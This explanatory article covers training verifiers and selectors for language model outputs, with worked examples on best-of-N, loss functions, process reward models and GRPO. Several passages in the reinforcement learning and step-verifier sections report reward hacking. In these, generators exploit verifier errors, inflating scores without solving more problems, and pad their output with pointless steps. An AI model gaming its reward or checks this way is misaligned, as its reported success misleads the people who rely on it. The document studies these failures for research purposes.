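# Training selectors and verifiers for language model outputs, and when reinforcement learning on ground truth is feasible

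## What does it mean to pick the best of several model outputs?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever passage it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code and work through mathematics. If it is asked the same question many times, it will often produce several different answers, some right and some wrong. Output selection means picking one of those answers to return. Some systems choose the most common answer. Others test each answer with a program, or use a second model trained to tell correct work from incorrect work. OpenAI researchers used a second model in this way in 2021 for grade-school math word problems.

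Selection helps because a model's typical attempt can be wrong even when one of its several attempts is correct. A developer who can find the correct one gets better answers from the same model by using more computation when the question comes in (test-time compute). Nobody has an answer key for a new question, but many old questions have one, and much of the work on selection uses those keys to train a selector that can then work without one.

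### Where the different answers come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text with that token added, so one early draw can make two attempts diverge. For example, a solution that opens by naming an unknown x continues differently from one that opens with a guess.

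The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 69 and 31 percent at 0.5. Close to zero, the software picks the more likely token nearly every time. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) points out that developers also get varied outputs by changing the worked examples in the prompt.

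The generator is the model that produces the attempts, and each attempt is a candidate. A selector is anything that picks one of the candidates, such as a vote, a program or a trained model. N is the number of candidates.

### Eight candidates for one question

Suppose a shop cuts the price of a coat by 20 percent, then raises the new price by 20 percent, and the coat now costs 96 dollars. What was the original price? The answer is 100 dollars, since 100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96. An easy mistake is to assume that the two changes cancel and answer 96. The table shows eight invented candidate outputs for this question, with scores from two invented verifiers.

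| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Score, verifier A | Score, verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | no | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 100 | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 96 | no | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 96 | no | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 92.16 | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 96 | no | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 100 | yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 96 | no | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The third column is the ground truth, a label for whether a candidate is correct. A checker is a program that decides correctness by rule. For the coat problem, it could compare the final number with 100; for code, it could run a suite of tests. A verifier is a trained model that estimates the label, usually as a score, without seeing the answer key. Many papers call both "verifiers", which is confusing because a checker that needs the correct answer is useless on a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

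A majority vote returns the most common final answer. Here that is 96, with five of the eight votes, and it is wrong. A perfect selector would return candidate 2 or candidate 7.

Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and returning the one that the selector ranks highest. Verifier A picks candidate 2, which is correct, while verifier B picks candidate 4, which is wrong, even though the two verifiers give seven of the eight candidates the same scores. Verifier B still does reasonably well by ordinary standards, since it ranks the correct candidate higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. But best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking, so the system gets the question wrong if the verifier scores even one wrong candidate above all the correct ones.

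Some systems instead use a verifier as a gate, accepting every candidate that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. At a threshold of 0.5, both verifiers in the table accept candidates 2, 4 and 7, so each has a true-positive rate of 2 out of 2 and a false-positive rate of 1 out of 6. Picking at random among those three candidates would give a correct answer two times in three.

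Real judges can do much worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a 2024 Meta model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, judged by eight language models. A judge picked at random accepted 93 percent of the correct answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a judge of the coat candidates would typically accept both correct ones and three of the six wrong ones. A random pick among those five would be right 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without a judge.

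A verifier can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct work. Iyengar found that when a software-writing agent had only one attempt per task, filtering that attempt through a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The verifier rejected good patches, and the agent had no second attempt.

### Coverage, and how much of it selection recovers

Coverage, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If the generator solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, coverage is

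1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.25, the rate in the table, eight attempts give a coverage of about 90 percent. Coverage is also an upper limit on the accuracy of selection, because when every candidate is wrong, any choice is wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) sets this out formally. A better verifier can bring a system closer to this limit, but only better or more candidates can raise it.

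The best-known illustration of the gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy uses Llama-3-8B, an old, small open model that Meta released in 2024. That year, other researchers published 10,000 of its attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Iyengar reused those attempts and found that coverage climbs to 98 percent as the number of samples grows, while majority-vote accuracy stays near 43 percent.

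More votes do not help, because a vote over many samples settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. The 43 percent is therefore roughly the share of problems on which this model's favourite answer is the correct one. On the rest, the correct answer turns up now and then and loses the count, as it did for the coat. Iyengar writes success as a product of two probabilities, that a correct candidate exists and that the selector picks it given that it exists. For the vote on MATH the first is 0.98 and the second works out at about 0.44, so nearly all the loss lies in the picking. (The same paper derives an exact success formula for imperfect verifiers, which matters later, for the question of how far selection can go.)

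The 98 percent figure presumably counts some correct answers reached by faulty reasoning as successes, because MATH problems end in short answers and the model gets 10,000 attempts at each. The figure also depends on very large N. Llama-3-8B solves an average MATH problem 27 percent of the time. If all problems were equally hard, the formula above would give 96 percent coverage after ten tries. The measured solve rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For those problems, a selector may have to find one correct candidate among hundreds or thousands.

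Current models score much higher before selection, so they have less room to improve on the familiar benchmarks. Tomihari and Ichikawa had two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, produce pools of three to five candidates and then judge their own pools. With Gemma, selection raised accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 83.2 to 87.6 percent. On the 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 98.4 percent, a difference of one problem. Qwen improved from 70 to 75 percent on a set of 40 contest problems, a difference of two problems, and from 52.5 to 53.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The selectors were untrained and the pools very small, so these results don't show how much a trained selector could gain, but they are a reason to expect smaller gains than those seen with Llama-3-8B.

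Selecting among several outputs can still improve results on harder tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts. The tasks require a model to work out the logic of compiled software without its source code. A perfect selector over four attempts would eliminate more than nine tenths of the single-attempt failures, but we can't tell from coverage alone how much of that gain an actual selector would achieve.

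### Is checking easier than producing?

Training a separate model to pick the best output makes most sense when recognising a correct answer is easier than finding one, which is often the case. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the factors takes a few seconds. A completed sudoku is also quick to check. A proof checker can quickly check a proof written in a formal language it can read, and good tests can quickly check a program, though not completely.

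The advantage varies a great deal by task and can reverse. Venktesh and colleagues describe some tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify, and others as the reverse. For example, a model can summarize a long document in seconds, but checking that the summary left out nothing important requires reading the document.

Many questions fall in between. A verifier checking an answer to a hard physics question without a key more or less has to solve the question itself, and if it resembles the generator it may go wrong at the same step. The results Iyengar reports are consistent with this. A third of the wrong answers to the mathematics problems got past at least six of the eight judges, so the judges largely made the same errors, and a panel of them offers less protection than its size suggests. Results also varied widely by subject. Iyengar tried returning the candidate with the highest score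 from Weaver, a system that combines the judgements of many models. This was right 86 to 93 percent of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81 percent for selection by individual judges. On GPQA it was right about 43 percent of the time, worse than the 46 to 49 percent from choosing among the candidates that a single judge call accepts.

Even checkers make mistakes. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, each with tests, and other researchers later wrote many more tests for the same tasks. Iyengar treated the larger set as ground truth and measured what share of wrong programs the original tests accepted. It was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o, a far stronger one from 2024. This is likely because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on cases that the original tests don't cover. So a checker that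 worked well with last year's generator may need to be re-evaluated with this year's. Rule-based checkers can also reject correct answers. In an example from Venktesh and colleagues, a program that compares strings rejects "120 minutes" when the key has "2 hours".

The premise is best tested on each task separately. It is most reliable for tasks where a rule can be used to check whether an answer is correct, and labels for those tasks are also easy to get.

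### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Developers train selectors in two main ways, and both rest on ground truth.

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs it should give. For a verifier, the input is a question with a candidate, and the target output is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The verifier gives a probability that the candidate is correct, and training software measures how far that is from the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. Verifier B gave 0.88 to candidate 2, which is correct, for a loss of 0.13. It gave 0.91 to candidate 4, which is wrong, so the true label got only 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. Most of the correction from these two examples would go toward fixing the error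 on candidate 4.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely. This requires no target output, so it suits cases where nobody has an example answer for the model to copy. For example, suppose a verifier must write a page of reasoning before its verdict. A dataset of correct verdicts doesn't include that reasoning, so supervised learning would need a person or a stronger model to write it. With reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own reasoning, and the reward depends only on whether the final verdict matches the ground truth.

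Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also differ in their data. A supervised dataset can be stored and reused to train any number of models. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new outputs as it changes, and each one needs a reward, so the source of rewards has to be fast and inexpensive enough to run many thousands of times. It also has to be hard to exploit, since training will strengthen whatever earns the reward, including tricks that earn it undeservedly.

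Reinforcement learning with rewards from a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is most often used to train the generator. The model answers questions, and the checker compares each final answer with the answer key. RLVR can also train a selector, which reads several candidate answers, picks one, and gets a reward of 1 if that candidate is correct.

A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek's R1 model made famous in January 2025. For each question the model produces a group of outputs, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group. The result is the output's advantage:

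A_i = (r_i − mean of group) / standard deviation of group

where r_i is the reward of output i. The eight coat candidates can serve as a group, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The rewards are then 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by eight; some software divides by seven, which changes the numbers slightly). Each correct candidate gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in candidates 2 and 7 and lowers it, by less per candidate, for the other six.

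The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger weight. If seven of the eight answers had been correct, each correct one would get only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. A question is useful to GRPO only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, so the method needs questions with suitable difficulty and known answers.

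GRPO also assigns credit coarsely, giving every token in an output the same advantage. If a candidate reasons well for nine lines and makes a mistake in the tenth, GRPO penalizes all ten. Over many samples, the good lines also appear in successful outputs, so the effect partly averages out.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, reports a score of 84.8 percent on GPQA when a learned scoring model chose among the model's outputs. This took the computing equivalent of 256 independent samples, and accuracy kept improving past the point where majority voting stopped improving. Anthropic said the model it was deploying did not include this method.

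Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described a second use, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs for which a model must write working fixes. For its "high compute" scores, the company sampled several fixes per bug, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4 percent this way, against 72.5 percent in the ordinary setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2 percent against 72.7. Anthropic did not state the number of attempts or separate the effect of the tests from that of the scoring model, so the gains of about seven points reflect both together. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent in the ordinary setting, averaged over ten trials. The trade publication R&D World attributed the model's higher score of 82 percent to the same combination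 of parallel attempts, visible tests and an internal scoring model.

All of these are benchmark configurations. Several products also sell parallel computation to users, but with much less detail about how the system produces one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the later GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode that performs more model work than the standard mode and charges for the extra tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) credits that mode's benchmark results to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. The product page for its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, gives benchmark results from February 2026 but does not explain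 how the system settles on an answer. These descriptions are compatible with a trained scorer, a vote, or a model that reads its own drafts and writes a new answer from them.

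## How is a verifier trained from labelled answers?

Most methods for training a verifier build on a recipe from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used GPT-3, mostly in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Even the larger version often failed at arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. To study this, the researchers commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with written solutions. They trained on 7,500 problems and tested on the other 1,000.

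### The 2021 recipe

In the first stage, Cobbe and colleagues produced a generator by fine-tuning GPT-3 (continuing its training) on the 7,500 problems and their human-written solutions. They stopped after two epochs, or passes through the data, to keep coverage over 100 attempts high. Further training kept improving the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike, and coverage peaked within the first few epochs and then fell.

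The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the key. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions. The generator wrote out its working each time. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of problems when it wrote the steps first, compared with 5.2 percent when it gave only the final answer.

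Finally, the researchers trained the verifier on the labelled solutions for one epoch. It started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. They reserved one token in its vocabulary for the verdict and turned that token's raw score into an estimate of correctness. On the test problems, they used best-of-N with 100 candidates.

### Two ways to measure the verifier's errors

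The usual loss for this kind of training is binary cross-entropy. If y is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and s is the verifier's score, the loss for one candidate is

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

One of the two terms is always zero, so this is the same loss worked out earlier for candidates 2 and 4. Averaged over all eight coat candidates, the loss is 0.47 for verifier A and 0.67 for verifier B. Giving every candidate a score of 0.25, the true share of correct ones, would result in an average loss of 0.56. Verifier B therefore does worse than a constant guess by this measure, although it ranks most pairs correctly. Its score of 0.91 for candidate 4 accounts for almost half of its total loss.

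Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, (s − y)², by default. For candidate 4 under verifier B, squared error is 0.83 and cross-entropy is 2.41. Squared error is at most 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. The choice made a negligible difference in their experiments.

The main alternative is a pairwise loss, based on a formula that Bradley and Terry devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Training takes one correct and one wrong candidate for the same question, with raw scores r⁺ and r⁻ that can be any number. The loss is

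L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the correct candidate wins. For the coat example, log(s / (1 − s)) converts each probability s in the table into a raw score. Candidate 2 has a raw score of 1.99. Verifier A gives candidate 4 a raw score of 0.08, so candidate 2 wins with probability 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Verifier B gives candidate 4 a raw score of 2.31, which lowers candidate 2's probability of winning to 0.42 and raises the loss to 0.87.

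The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every raw score would leave it unchanged. This works for best-of-N, which needs only a ranking, but less well for a gate, because the same threshold can mean different things if scores shift between questions. The pairwise loss also can't use a question whose candidates are all right or all wrong, while cross-entropy can use both kinds.

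### What the OpenAI experiments found

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model answering on its own. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as roughly the gain from a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing and then scoring 100 candidates with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model, because the computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its parameters.

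The gain also depended on the number of training problems, and with small training sets the verifier did not help at all. The researchers think this is because a verifier can memorise the answers to a few hundred problems faster than it can learn what sound reasoning looks like. Larger verifiers needed fewer problems to become useful.

The researchers compared a verifier that gives one score at the end of a solution with one that gives a score after every token. Scoring every token is harder because the verifier must predict the outcome from only part of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, and it was still improving when the end-only verifier had begun to overfit (to memorise its training examples at the expense of new ones). The advantage seems to come largely from this resistance to overfitting, because the end-only verifier reached about the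 same level when the researchers added dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of the network during training.

They also kept training the verifier to predict the text of solutions alongside the verdicts, as an ordinary language model does with text. This second addition helped more consistently than the first and improved the verifier throughout, presumably because learning how solutions usually run helps a model detect one that goes wrong.

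A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspected that their verifiers relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly, which would explain why verifier size mattered so little. More recently, Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a verifier with only about 2 million parameters. Its input is the numbers that the generator computed internally while writing, sampled at the end of each reasoning step, rather than the candidate's text. It learns from final-answer labels alone. On four mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat a text-reading verifier of 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. The method requires access to the generator's internal computations, which most users of commercial models don't have.

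With the 2021 verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote among the answers of the highest-ranked candidates gave better results than using the top one alone. It worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

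### Learning from the solutions that self-training throws away

The 2021 recipe collects its solutions once, from one generator. A generator can also improve by training on its own correct solutions, but it then makes different mistakes, which are missing from an older verifier's training data. In a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model attempts each training problem, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process, leaving the wrong solutions unused.

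*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. In each of three rounds, the current generator wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a checker labelled them by final answer for mathematics and by running tests for code. The method then added the correct solutions to the training data for the next generator, and all the solutions to the training data for the verifier. The verifier's training data therefore included mistakes from a series of improving generators, including the subtler mistakes that better generators make.

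To train it, they paired correct solutions with wrong solutions to the same problem and used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of the pairwise loss. DPO doesn't need a separate output for the verdict. The raw score of a solution y to a problem x is

r(x, y) = β log [V(y|x) / G(y|x)],

where V(y|x) is the probability that the verifier, itself a language model, gives to the whole solution, G(y|x) is the probability that the model had given it before this training, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of a correct solution by 5 and lowered that of a wrong one by 3. The raw scores are then 0.5 and −0.3, the difference is 0.8, and the loss is 0.37. When it came to picking among new candidates, Hosseini and colleagues simply ranked them by V(y|x).

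The V-STaR paper tested this method on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Compared with earlier methods of self-training and verification, accuracy rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 to 12 points on programming. The 7-billion-parameter version with its verifier beat the plain 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K. Part of the gain over self-training alone comes from sampling, because V-STaR picked from 64 candidates while the self-trained generators answered once. The comparison with other verifiers is fairer, because the team gave the competing methods the same 48 training solutions per problem, all collected in one round. V-STaR still scored higher.

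### Scoring the reasoning by how well it fits the answer

V-STaR ranks a solution by how probable it is given the problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) instead uses the probability of the reasoning given both the problem and the answer. An "inverse" model reads a question with its answer and learns to write the reasoning that connects them. The training data consist only of questions and correct answers, because the generator supplies the reasoning.

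At first, Korman trained the inverse model on the generator's correct solutions alone. It tended to ignore the answer, probably because an answer is a few tokens long and the reasoning runs to hundreds. So he added a second term that also uses the wrong solutions:

L = max(m − (ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻), 0).

Here ℓ⁺ is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to reasoning that ended in a correct answer, ℓ⁻ is the same average for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and m is the required margin between them, which he set to 1. If ℓ⁺ is −0.4 and ℓ⁻ is −0.9, the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the gap reaches 1, this term is zero and no longer affects the gradient.

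The inverse model scores a new candidate by computing the average log-probability of the candidate's reasoning, given the answer the candidate reached. This requires no answer key and only one pass over the candidate.

Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 29 as 2 × 7 + 3 × 5. He drew 32 candidates per question and counted only questions with at least one correct and one wrong candidate, since the choice of selector makes no difference on the rest.

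| How the candidate was chosen | Countdown, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Random choice | 56.1 | 63.8 |

On Countdown, the inverse model had an error rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 24.7 percent for majority vote. Stopping at the first candidate above a set score gave 96.2 percent accuracy after about four attempts on average. But Countdown is a favorable test for the method, because its answer is a complete expression that reveals most of the solution and so gives the reasoning a lot to fit. Picking the candidate with the shortest reasoning closes about half of the gap between voting and the inverse model. Countdown also doesn't require a trained verifier, because a program can evaluate the expression and check whether it hits the target.

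On GSM8K, where answers are single numbers, as in many practical uses, the inverse model's advantage of 1.1 points over voting is within the noise. It did better than voting on the 141 questions where wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones, choosing correctly 38.3 percent of the time against 19.3 percent. On the other 331 it did worse, at 92.7 percent against 99.7. A verifier like this would be most useful if the system could detect when the vote is likely to be wrong, which is hard without the correct answer.

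### When flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

All these verifiers learn from labels that depend only on a solution's final answer. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning, and that their method labels those as correct. In the coat problem, a candidate solution might use the fact that a 20 percent cut followed by a 20 percent rise takes off 4 percent overall, and so add 4 dollars to 96. This gives the right answer, 100 dollars, but only because 4 percent of the original price happens to be 4 dollars. If the coat now cost 48 dollars, the same method would give 52 instead of 50.

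Occasional errors of this kind do limited damage, because the training data contains many other solutions in which the same faulty step leads to a wrong answer. A shortcut that usually works on the training problems is worse, because the verifier will learn to score it highly. Guessing adds more noise when there are few possible answers. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question gets a positive label one time in four.

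A verifier can sometimes give a low score to a flawed solution that was labelled correct. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which the final answer was right but the explanation was faulty. The low score counts as an error when the verifier is graded against the answer key. That grading suits a user who wants only the number, but not a student reading the explanation.

One remedy is to have people judge the reasoning. *OPV* (2025) trains a verifier to find errors in a summary of the reasoning, because modern models' full reasoning is long and hard to follow. The verifier can therefore only catch errors that remain in the summary. Experts judge solutions in rounds, and the current verifier helps choose which ones they judge next, which reduces the expert time needed.

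### Labels for single steps

A more common remedy is to label every step of a solution. A verifier trained on these labels is called a step-level verifier, or process reward model. It can reject the lucky candidate above because of the step that adds 4 dollars, and it can locate the error in a wrong solution.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, OpenAI's 2023 collection of judgements on the steps of mathematics solutions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) points to the time and cost of such annotation, and to the difficulty of defining a correct intermediate step. For example, a step may be true but useless, or contain a mistake that a later step corrects.

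Researchers therefore looked for ways to label steps using only the final answer as ground truth. The usual method, which the Math-Shepherd system helped popularise, cuts a solution off after some step and has a model finish it several times. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the label for that step. Continuations should often succeed after a sound step and mostly fail after a serious mistake. The verifier can still be trained with cross-entropy, using this fraction as the label instead of 0 or 1.

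The table shows both kinds of label for an invented candidate that gets the coat problem wrong. A person or a strong model marks the first incorrect step. By the usual convention, the steps before it get a 1, that step gets a 0, and training ignores any later steps.

| Step | Label from a judge | Continuations that reach 100 dollars | Label from continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price fell by 20 percent and then rose by 20 percent. | 1 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
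| The two changes cancel out. | 0 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| So the original price was 96 dollars. | ignored | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |

The first step is correct, but it gets only 0.3 because the generator usually fails on this question. A continuation label measures a particular model's chance of success from that point, and a stronger model would give a different number. The second step is wrong, but one continuation corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. Venktesh and colleagues describe a common variant that would label this step correct, because it accepts any step from which at least one of a fixed number of continuations succeeds.

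The labels are also noisy. With ten continuations, a true success rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 in the table could easily be due to chance. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, and the method already uses many. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per problem and eight continuations from each partial solution. If each solution has six steps, that is 720 continuations per problem, compared with 100 solutions in the 2021 recipe.

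A strong model can mark the errors instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, cites comparisons which found that labels from continuations can be less reliable than those from people or model judges, and that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree improves label quality. Qwen's developers combined continuations with a model judge for their step-level verifier. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) instead trains two verifiers, one on the first incorrect step as marked by GPT-4.1, and the other on the chance of finishing correctly, estimated from ten continuations per step. Separate verifiers make sense because whether a step is right is a different question from whether the attempt is worth continuing.

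Other sources of step labels require less work. A verifier that gives a score after every token, as in the 2021 recipe, estimates the chance of success partway through a solution. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses these estimates to label steps without sampling any continuations. If adding a step lowers the score by more than a set percentage, that step counts as the first error. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3, for example, is a drop of 57 percent. The labels can be no better than the verifier that produces them. For proofs written in ordinary language, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases step labels on Lean, a proof checker.

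The amount of labelling a step-level verifier needs has also fallen. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used 1 percent of the labels in PRM800K to train a verifier that reasons in writing about each step, and it outperformed conventional step-level verifiers. In MBZUAI's *ReProbe*, a verifier with fewer than 10 million parameters reads the generator's internal state. Its training data came from more than 30,000 attempts at PRM800K problems. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps for one version, and the generator labelled its own steps for another.

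*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier without step labels. The verifier writes its reasoning, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the whole solution, but the reward depends only on whether the overall verdict is correct. The argument is that the verifier will learn to check the steps if it has to check them to get the overall verdict right. This seems plausible for long derivations, but if the verifier can recognise a wrong answer without following the steps, the reward doesn't correct errors in its step verdicts.

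### From step scores to a choice of candidate

Best-of-N needs one score per candidate, so the system has to combine the step scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.95, and another has 0.8 four times. Their averages are close, at 0.76 and 0.80, but their lowest scores are far apart, at 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the scores also gives the solution with the bad step a much lower score, but it penalises long solutions. Thirty steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.40, even though every step scored high.

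A step-level verifier can also guide the system before a solution is complete. The system writes several possible next steps, keeps the ones with the highest scores and continues from those, so it doesn't have to finish hopeless attempts. This makes the verifier's errors more harmful, because the system must keep a good attempt at every round. If the search keeps the right path with probability 0.98 at each of 50 steps, it keeps that path to the end only 36 percent of the time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can make standard methods of this kind fail badly. They study methods that can backtrack from a bad choice.

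### Why step-level verifiers are hard to use in training

DeepSeek trained R1, the best-known reasoning model of 2025, with rule-based checks and no scores for single steps. Venktesh and colleagues class it among the systems that verify outcomes. Step scores seem like an obvious improvement to reinforcement learning because GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, but R1 did not use them.

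Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a step. Mathematics solutions often have line breaks between steps, and many datasets split them there. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* splits solutions by rule, then requires each step to have between 10 and 2,048 tokens. A step can therefore be a short equation or several pages of reasoning that include a mistake and its correction. Outside mathematics, there may be no natural place to split an answer.

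The scores are also unreliable. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often noisy and difficult to evaluate. Noise matters more in training than in selection. With best-of-N, a faulty score does harm only if one of the N candidates happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that exploit the verifier's errors, so they become more common as training goes on.

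This happened in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026), which trained a generator directly on a verifier's combined step scores. The scores rose, but the generator solved no more problems, as measured by the checker. The paper's remedy adds step scores to GRPO but does not let them override the checker where its feedback is reliable.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that wrong outputs that the verifier misses can make training collapse within five model updates. A likely contributor is that reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for all steps, so a generator can increase its total reward by writing more steps that are true but pointless. The paper instead bases credit on the lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise.

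Another defence is to retrain the verifier on the generator's latest outputs. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, which does this using only final-answer labels, with no separate step labelling. Retraining this way avoids judging new outputs with an outdated verifier, but requires training a second model throughout the run.

### Testing the step that seemed to decide the outcome

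Continuations avoid the problem of a generator fooling the verifier, because the checker determines their outcomes. But testing every step this way takes a lot of compute, particularly for agents, which are models that use tools or software over many turns. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) searches for the step where a failed run went wrong. It samples eight continuations at widely spaced points, narrows the search around the largest drop in success rate, and then samples 32 on each side of the suspected step. Even so, the search takes an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

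*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by having a model guess which part of a run mattered. Its method, ProVer, assigns credit during training and does not choose among finished candidates. It starts with a GRPO group that contains both successes and failures. A judge model reads a successful run, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and proposes a short stretch of the successful run that may explain why it succeeded. ProVer then restores the situation just before and just after that stretch, and runs several new continuations from each point.

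Suppose two of eight continuations succeed when started before the stretch, and six of eight succeed when started after it. The estimated benefit of the actions in that stretch is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. ProVer multiplies this estimate by a constant and adds the result to the GRPO advantage of the stretch's tokens. If the estimate is zero or negative, ProVer adds nothing. A bad guess by the judge therefore mostly wastes computation, although with so few continuations an ordinary stretch can still get a bonus by chance.

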